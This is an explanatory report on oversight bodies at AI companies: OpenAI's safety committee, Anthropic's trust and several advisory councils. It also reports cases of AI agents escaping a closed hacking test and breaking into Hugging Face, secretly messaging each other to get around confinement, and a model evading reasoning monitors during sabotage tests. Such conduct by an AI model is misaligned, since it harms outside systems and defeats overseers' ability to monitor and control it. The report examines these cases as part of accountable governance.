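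The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes that separate senior staff now handle biology and cybersecurity inside existing teams, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Specialists may well do better work this way. But the 2023 framework made the preparedness team responsible for combining the evidence on different risks into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. Unless Jain's office now does this, the group could get good reports on individual risks without one that considers them together.

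As part of a reorganisation, Google was preparing in late August to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Some employees feared the move would make the team less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models.

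The move has some merit, since the assessors would no longer work for the laboratory that wants to launch the models. But lobbyists would rather tell governments that a model is safe, so the team may just come under pressure from them instead. It could also lose the informal contact with engineers that lets a reviewer hear about a problem early.

### Knowing a lot and depending on the boss

That early contact is the best argument for internal review. Google staff blocked the 13 emotions before any customer could use them, while Axon's outside advisers had about 48 hours to respond to the plan for drones in schools. Insiders can also ask for another test, read the raw results and suggest a repair that engineers can make. An outsider who meets the company four times a year can do very little of this.

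The councils' dependence on the company matters most when a refusal would be expensive. Microsoft, IBM and Google made their best-known refusals before ChatGPT, and each gave up a sale or feature it could easily do without. Holding back Bard would have left Google without a product to match its most threatening competitor in years. The Astra delay is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a larger loss, but it came just after a public break-in by one of OpenAI's models, when carelessly releasing another dangerous model would have looked terrible.

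This dependence can influence reviewers even if nobody threatens them. A member of OpenAI's advisory group who keeps asking for delays might not get another one-year term. Longer terms would help, as would a rule that only the directors can remove a member. OpenAI already lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, apart from highly sensitive details, so they can at least find out when the chief executive has ignored it.

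## OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust, 2023–2026

Most internal reviewers at AI companies answer to the chief executive, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each also created a body that doesn't. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can hold back a model's release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, which employs the company's chief executive, but it can't hold back a release itself.

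### From Altman's dismissal to Kolter's committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a company that could take investors' money. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but they explained their decision badly, and by moving to Microsoft the staff could have taken most of OpenAI's value with them.

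OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee six months later, the same month several researchers left the company and voiced safety concerns. Altman led it alongside directors including Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to Roth in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. A chief executive who wants to launch a product is badly placed to judge whether to delay it. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety, and Altman stepped down from the committee.

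Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who took over the committee in September 2024, was the only AI researcher among its four members. Paul Nakasone had led US Cyber Command, and Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer of OpenAI through its chatbot service, Poe. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of every major model and that the committee would approve the company's safety framework.

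### What the attorneys general secured

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily. It needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. They supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit owned a very valuable charitable asset. They investigated and negotiated for more than a year, then let the plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for about 20 commitments.

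The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in the company, OpenAI Group. It also holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend all the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

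On questions of safety and security, the agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation would normally weigh.

Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count that as a reason to launch, but OpenAI's directors can't. They can still argue that a delay would hurt the mission, because security teams need the model to find flaws in their software, or because a less careful rival would get ahead. They could even argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research. An executive who wants to launch will nearly always have an argument like these, so the rule is weaker than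 it sounds. It does at least require people to make that argument instead of just saying the company needs the money.

It's also unclear which decisions the rule covers. OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who had opposed the restructuring. Releasing a model that can write cyberattacks obviously counts. Deciding how much computing power to use for monitoring agents during a test probably should count too, but it looks like an ordinary budget decision, so a manager might make it without asking a director.

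The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee held the power to delay a model "along with the full board", so the 2025 wording is stronger. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

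Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They are still an improvement, because OpenAI had set up the earlier arrangement and could have ended it on its own, whereas now it would have to answer to two state governments. The agreements require leaders of both the nonprofit and the company to meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weakening its own special shares.

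### Two formal delays and the Astra release

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from being a nonprofit. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

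Kolter's testimony about the delays is the best evidence that the committee does something. He was under oath, and few oversight bodies at AI companies are known to have delayed a product. But he didn't give details of the models, the length of the delays or what the company fixed in the meantime. Two one-day delays would mean much less than two month-long ones. OpenAI was also defending its governance at the trial, so its witnesses had a reason to describe the committee as active.

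Kolter spoke of "requesting" delays both in court and in his 2025 interview, while the agreements let the committee "require" safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell a request from a requirement as long as the company agrees to every request. The difference would matter only if Altman refused, and according to Kolter, Altman never has.

The committee's role in the September 2026 release of Astra, OpenAI's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, is less clear. OpenAI announced two days before the launch that the model's safeguards were good enough under its safety framework. The committee should have received a briefing on a model this dangerous and could have delayed it, so it presumably accepted the release. But neither the announcement nor the safety summary OpenAI published at launch mentions the committee.

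In a simulation modelled on the July break-in, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. However, Astra was harder to supervise. It had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so undetected. Someone had to decide that Astra's better behaviour was worth the loss of visibility. To its credit, OpenAI published the evidence on both sides, but it did not publish the committee's view of that evidence.

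Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or the company's own Safety Advisory Group and executives may have decided on it first.

### What the committee knew before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face.

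OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In May, one team noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages, but didn't understand how serious it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of activity. They decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

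OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about any of this. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) described only what the committee did afterwards. The committee oversaw the company's investigation, which involved outside advisers, and received regular briefings on new controls that slowed research.

The committee probably didn't know about the warnings. If it did know and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. The staff on call dealt with the June alarm themselves, and Reuters reported that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Directors can't read every alert, so somebody has to decide in advance which ones must reach them. Alerts about agents secretly cooperating to get around their confinement would be good candidates.

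The committee's best-known power, delaying a launch, would also have been no help, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have required better monitoring of internal tests, but only if it had asked about them before anything went wrong. A committee that mainly sees models when they are nearly ready for customers can easily overlook the months before, when a model may already be dangerous and its safeguards may be switched off.

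### The case that the committee is too thin

Not For Private Gain published its critique in September 2026, six weeks after the break-in became public. Its authors come from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, and have been arguing with OpenAI for some time. (OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin, at his home while preparing for the Musk case.) In their verdicts on some of the main commitments, they credit OpenAI where they think it has kept its word.

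| Commitment of October 2025 | Verdict in September 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The charter contains the rule, but the break-in casts doubt on the practice |
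| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet, with a deadline in late October |
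| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | First report not yet published |

The strongest complaint is about staff. All the committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that anyone works for them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor may be right about who runs the tests, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of the body that is supposed to check them.

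A committee without staff has to rely on briefings from the people it oversees. It can ask for more data, as Kolter says it often does, but it has to know what to ask for. It could also hear from employees directly, if they feel safe approaching it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which the company says had nothing to do with speaking out, probably discouraged them from doing so. In 2025, Calvin said he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff.

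The critics' second complaint is that the two boards are nearly the same. In early September the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. They are supposed to put the mission first when they meet as the nonprofit's board, but they are the same people who approved the company's plans. In the agreements, OpenAI addressed this with a yearly training session on the different duties of each role, which seems unlikely to change any director's mind about a product launch.

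Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run a digital bank and a large American bank that are both OpenAI customers. Customers want the best model soon, and a director whose business depends on it might find a delay less appealing than an outsider would. A customer doesn't necessarily want OpenAI to be reckless, though, and a bank has good reasons to worry about models that are good at hacking.

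Overlapping boards have some advantages. Directors who sit on both know the company's plans, and two completely separate boards could spend their time fighting. The attorneys general accepted this trade-off when they asked for only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board. The safety committee also has some independence, since Altman no longer sits on it.

The paper also found that OpenAI had made its enforceable promises weaker than its voluntary ones. In May 2026 the company published a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of such a framework. OpenAI's older framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until it has suitable safeguards, and it applies to models that OpenAI uses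 only internally. The new framework leaves out the requirement to stop development and mostly covers models that customers can use. OpenAI still follows the older framework, at least in part, but California can't fine it for breaking promises that appear only in that document.

### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, where he became the second member able to notice what a technical report left out. He had led research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers.

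When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over the next three years, that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. These were rough personal estimates and didn't come from a model. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He hoped to help OpenAI do better, and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He thought outsiders should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that they can verify.

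Taylor welcomed the appointment, and the OpenAI Foundation praised Christiano as an independent voice and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Given his views, it would be surprising if he served for years without objecting to a release, and his resignation would be a much stronger warning than an ordinary director's.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his new loyalty to OpenAI but doesn't restrict what he does on the committee. It also means the government loses one of its best-known experts for some of its most technical work.

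Christiano will attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Like Kolter, he is a director only of the nonprofit, so he appears to be the second separate director OpenAI had promised to appoint by late October. The Foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments in its announcement but did not explicitly identify him as that director. With him, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom were also directors of the company and could still easily outvote the two separate ones.

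The first yearly report on the mission was also due around the end of October. It had not appeared by early September, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. Not For Private Gain wanted it to cover when the committee had delayed models, what the committee knew before the break-in and what staff it had. OpenAI didn't promise this much detail, so it could technically meet its commitment with a report full of the Foundation's grants and no information about oversight.

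### California goes to court

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was fairly pleased with the deal he negotiated over OpenAI's recapitalization, and said its concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In August 2026 he opened a formal investigation into the break-in, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

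California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which it argues makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from its current ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

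Bonta is suing the Foundation as well as the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

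OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic and Meta models did also get into other organisations' systems during tests. Pusateri added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. These are reasonable points about what OpenAI did after July, but they do less to answer the charge that its staff had seen the warning signs since May.

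The court has not yet ruled, and a public nuisance claim over software is unusual enough that Bonta could lose even if his account of the facts is right. The case may still answer the question about the committee, because lawyers on both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which is how the public learned about the two delays. Bonta had negotiated an internal check on OpenAI in the 2025 arrangement, but when he thought the company's safety practices had failed, he relied on his own powers.

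### Anthropic's trust and its special shares

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. It is a purpose trust, which pursues a goal rather than managing money for particular people. Its goal is Anthropic's own public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

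The trust holds Anthropic's Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic phased in this right over time and as it raised more money, and promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could greatly change the company.

The design calls for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a search of about a year. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the company's influence over membership should fade. The first five were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and the researcher Paul Christiano,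 who has now joined OpenAI's committee.

Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's work on AI policy. Christiano left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026. Few people understand AI, have no financial stake in it and hold no conflicting job, and Christiano's career suggests that the same few will keep being chosen for oversight roles.

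The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, that April. Anthropic then announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of its board.

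The trust could probably have appointed a majority of Anthropic's board sooner. Time magazine reported in May 2024 that the trust would gain the right to fill three of the five seats that November. If that schedule held, the trustees waited well over a year to use all of their power. They may have been looking for the right people, or they may have trusted the existing directors and seen no urgency. But founders and investors keep control of a board until the trust fills its seats.

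The trustees' choices are also rather conventional. All four new directors are known for running large businesses, and none for research on AI safety. This isn't necessarily bad, since Narasimhan comes from an industry where independent monitors can recommend stopping a trial, and executives may find it harder to mislead experienced managers about budgets and deadlines. But these directors may be less able to spot misleading claims about a model. OpenAI's committee, with Kolter and Christiano, has more expertise in the technology.

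### How shareholders could rewrite the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The trustees can agree on most changes with Anthropic's board or with its other shareholders. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic calls a failsafe. The required share rises as the trust gains power.

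The failsafe is easy to defend because five people with no stake in a company and almost nobody to answer to could make terrible decisions, and without it shareholders would have little recourse beyond the courts. It is also the obvious weak point, because the trustees would most need their power in a serious dispute over money, such as whether to give up a very profitable model, and that is when shareholders would have the strongest reason to take it away.

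How much the supermajority provision weakens the trust depends on who can vote and on numbers that Anthropic did not include in its announcement. A lawyer for Anthropic told Time in 2024 that the shares held by Amazon and Google, two of its biggest investors, carried no votes and would not count towards the supermajority. This makes it harder for either company to take over, but it also leaves the decision to a smaller group, which presumably includes the founders whose conduct the trust is meant to check.

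If, to use invented figures, the threshold were 80% and the founders and staff held 35% of the votes, they could block any attempt by outside investors to weaken the trust. They could also weaken it with the support of investors holding another 45%, perhaps by promising higher profits. The trust is therefore very safe if the founders support it, but if they have fallen out with the trustees, its safety depends on what a fairly small number of investment funds want. Selling shares to the public could bring in many more voters, but these would mostly be funds too, and few would have bought the shares to protect a trust.

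### Power over releases and power over directors

OpenAI's committee is better placed to deal with a single dangerous model. If testers find a serious problem ten days before a launch, Kolter can ask for a delay and, on paper, insist on it. Anthropic's trustees would first have to hear about the problem, and the company doesn't need their permission to release a model. They could try to persuade the directors and, if that failed, replace the ones they had chosen. But the new directors would need time to understand the dispute, and by then customers would probably have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework required the board to consult the trust before changing the framework, but not to get its agreement.

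The trust's power is slower but covers much more. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, change the budget for safety tests or set up a committee like OpenAI's. Directors can also address problems like the culture Bonta complains about at OpenAI, which a right to delay releases can't fix because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, not after a launch.

OpenAI's Foundation also has this broader power, through its Class N shares. On paper its right is more complete than the trust's, because it appoints all the company's directors. But nine of the people who would vote on removing a company director are company directors themselves. Anthropic's trustees don't sit on Anthropic's board, so when they vote to dismiss a director, they aren't voting on themselves or on a colleague they meet every month.

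Both arrangements are vulnerable to a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. Employees at both companies own shares or hope to, and a long fight over safety could cost them a lot of money. If trustees or directors removed a popular chief executive without convincing the staff that they had good reasons, the staff could threaten to leave. Anthropic's trustees could prepare by getting to know the company's researchers before a crisis, and Kolter's committee at OpenAI could publish more about why it delayed those two models.

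## Expert advisory councils at AI developers since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic also have advisory councils, which lack the legal powers of OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust. Google expected its 2019 council to discuss subjects ranging from face recognition to fairness, whereas most of the newer councils cover only one subject.

| Council | Announced | Subject | Members at the start |
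|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Advisory Group | May 2024 | Technology and product strategy | Four technology executives and investors |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission | April 2025 | The nonprofit's charitable work | Four public figures and a convener |
| Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council | April 2025 | Effects of AI on the economy | Academic economists |
| Anthropic's national security council | August 2025 | Government and defence uses of AI | Former politicians and security officials |
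| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | October 2025 | Mental health and healthy use of ChatGPT | Eight researchers and doctors |

### A commission on OpenAI's charity

In April 2025, while still trying to free its commercial arm from its nonprofit's control, OpenAI appointed a temporary board to advise on the nonprofit's philanthropy. The best-known member was Dolores Huerta, then 95, who founded a farmworkers' union with Cesar Chavez in the 1960s (AP News, *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*, 2025). The others were Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher; Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor; and Robert Ross, a paediatrician who had run The California Endowment, a large health foundation. According to OpenAI, Daniel Zingale, who convened the group, had advised California governors of both parties and been a senior vice president at Ross's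 foundation.

Fortune (2025) suspected that the commission had more to do with winning public support for the restructuring than with philanthropy. If so, OpenAI didn't get quite what it wanted. The commission spent three months consulting more than 500 people and 100 organisations. Its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano et al., 2025), urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety. It also recommended that the nonprofit keep its oversight of the business, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. These recommendations went well beyond the commission's original task of gathering views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues".

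The commission's July report backed a decision OpenAI had already announced in May, after talks with the attorneys general, to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's directors published the report and thanked the commission, and the company soon set up a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community groups, citing the commission's work. Making the nonprofit independent proved harder, since it and the company kept nearly the same directors.

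### Councils that leave few traces

Meta chose its advisers from the technology business. They were Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify, the investor Charlie Songhurst, and Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub. Meta didn't pay them for the role. By the summer of 2025, Songhurst and Collison had joined Meta's board of directors, and Friedman was working on AI at the company. Meta had picked the advisers for their knowledge of building and funding technology, and none of them studied the effects of technology on users.

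Anthropic's economic council includes Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and John Horton of MIT. It advises on research such as the Anthropic Economic Index, which analyzes conversations with the chatbot Claude to estimate how people use AI at work. Anthropic publishes the index and much of the data behind it, so other economists can check the results, but they can't tell what the council contributed.

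Anthropic's national security council includes Roy Blunt, a former senator, Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Their experience should have been useful in early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It isn't publicly known whether they advised Anthropic on where to hold firm or tried to calm Pentagon officials. Little is public about how often Anthropic's two councils meet or how much the company pays their members.

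OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is even more obscure. It's unclear who sits on it, when OpenAI created it, whether its members are outsiders and whether it can do more than advise. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that all three bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety".

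In September 2026 OpenAI also announced an advisory group on mathematics, which it called independent. One of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, at a speed that surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the group will guide how the company reviews and announces such results. OpenAI has very little to lose by taking this advice, since it would only have to write a clearer proof or delay an announcement.

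### The well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Seven weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The council's members included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital; David Mohr, a Northwestern professor who works on digital treatments for depression and anxiety; and Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit commission. Ars Technica noted that the council did not include a suicide prevention expert (*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*).

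By June 2026 the announcement on OpenAI's website listed six members instead of eight. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, and Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist, were no longer listed. OpenAI did not explain the change on the page.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it pays council members, if anything. The closest evidence is Przybylski's profile on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* page, where he declared his seat on the council and wrote that he gives "any profits" to charity. He also declared a seat on Google's Expert Advisory on Youth & Tech, so two competitors were consulting him on much the same subject.

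In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but gave no schedule and didn't commit to publishing the council's advice. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which means the advisers have no veto.

In its announcement, OpenAI credited the members with only one change, which was made before the council existed. While designing parental controls for ChatGPT, the company consulted some of them individually about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments made the messages sound more caring. The wording matters because a parent who gets such a message will probably be frightened, but the change is fairly small.

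OpenAI has reported a much larger effect from a different group of experts. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two weeks after the council's launch, OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it teach ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards help, and that responses falling short of its standard had dropped by 65–80%. Because OpenAI set the standard itself, the figure is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. Still, clinicians who help to train a model can change what it tells millions of people, while the council mostly talks to the staff who make policy.

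### The adult mode dispute

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so he probably hadn't asked the council either.

When people objected, Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which cinemas show to adults but not to children. This argument is serious because adults can buy erotic novels, and a company whose chatbot refuses to write one is making a choice on their behalf.

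OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. Most public information about the meeting comes from a later Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns, and they unanimously objected. The Decoder also mentions a vote, but NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* describes only warnings, so there may not have been a formal vote.

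The members worried mainly that users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that talked to them about sex, and that minors would get access to it. One member, thinking of people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". NDTV reported this as a warning against launching without strong safeguards, which differs slightly from asking OpenAI to drop the idea.

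The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, and at one stage of testing it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI estimated internally that roughly 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the software would treat about 12 million of them as adults, though many would never ask for erotica. OpenAI could reduce the number by treating users as minors whenever the software was unsure of their age, but more adults would then have to prove their age, which would undermine the feature's aim of treating them like adults.

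Some OpenAI staff had similar concerns, listing compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships among the risks. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also raised concerns about the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her soon afterwards. The company told reporters that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, according to TechRadar.

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to work on other products first. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company still planned to allow some text-only adult conversations, closer to "smut" than to pornography. It was also training its models to discourage users from forming an exclusive bond with the chatbot.

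Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date in September.

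### How much the council had to do with it

The advisers got roughly the result they wanted, but other pressures on OpenAI also contributed. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers found that when they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the biggest risks to its business.

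The timing also suggests that the council had little influence. OpenAI heard its objections in January and kept working on the feature for about two months. If the filters had worked and investors had expected large profits, OpenAI would probably have launched the feature.

The council may still have influenced how the plan ended. OpenAI's research will cover emotional attachment, which was one of the members' main worries, although employees had raised it as well. Someone also leaked an adviser's phrase, "sexy suicide coach", to the Journal, and other reporters repeated it. OpenAI is defending lawsuits over suicides, so it can't comfortably launch a product that its own adviser has described in those words. The leak may well have had more effect than the meeting, and it could also lead OpenAI to tell its advisers less.

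The episode also shows a limit of narrow councils. Experts in mental health and child development are good at spotting harm to vulnerable users, but they have no particular reason to speak up for adults who would enjoy the feature safely. Executives have to weigh the interests of both groups. That is a reasonable argument for keeping such a council advisory, but it doesn't justify announcing a product before consulting the council.

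### Specialists compared with the earlier panels

It is too soon to tell whether the newer councils will last longer than those of 2018–2020. Among the earlier councils, Google's lasted nine days and Axon's four years, while Salesforce still listed its council in 2026. Of the newer bodies, the nonprofit commission was temporary from the start, and OpenAI's well-being council is barely a year old and has apparently lost a quarter of its members.

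Choosing specialists seems to have avoided the trouble that ended Google's council, since employees are unlikely to petition against a professor who studies treatments for anxiety. But the shift to specialists is only partial. A labour leader sat on OpenAI's commission, and a former senator sits on Anthropic's security council. Companies presumably want such people partly for their contacts and reputations.

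DeepMind's health panel is the fairest comparison for the well-being council, because it also covered a single subject. OpenAI hasn't promised yearly reports like the panel's, and the public learned of the council's most important advice from a newspaper.

Defenders of these councils can fairly reply that frank advice is easier to give in private, and that a few meetings with good researchers are much less trouble than a badly designed product. The parental controls are a modest example of such advice being useful. Critics see the councils as ethics washing, in which experts lend their credentials to decisions the company has already made. The well-being council is good evidence for their view, since Altman announced adult mode on the day the council launched and OpenAI told the members it would go ahead whatever they thought.

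So far, OpenAI's advisers have most clearly influenced how it carries out a decision, such as the wording of a message to parents, and have had much less effect on whether it goes ahead. Adult mode could still provide a better test of their influence. If OpenAI revives the feature, it could publish the council's advice and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

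## Directors' legal duty to oversee AI risk and the White House accord

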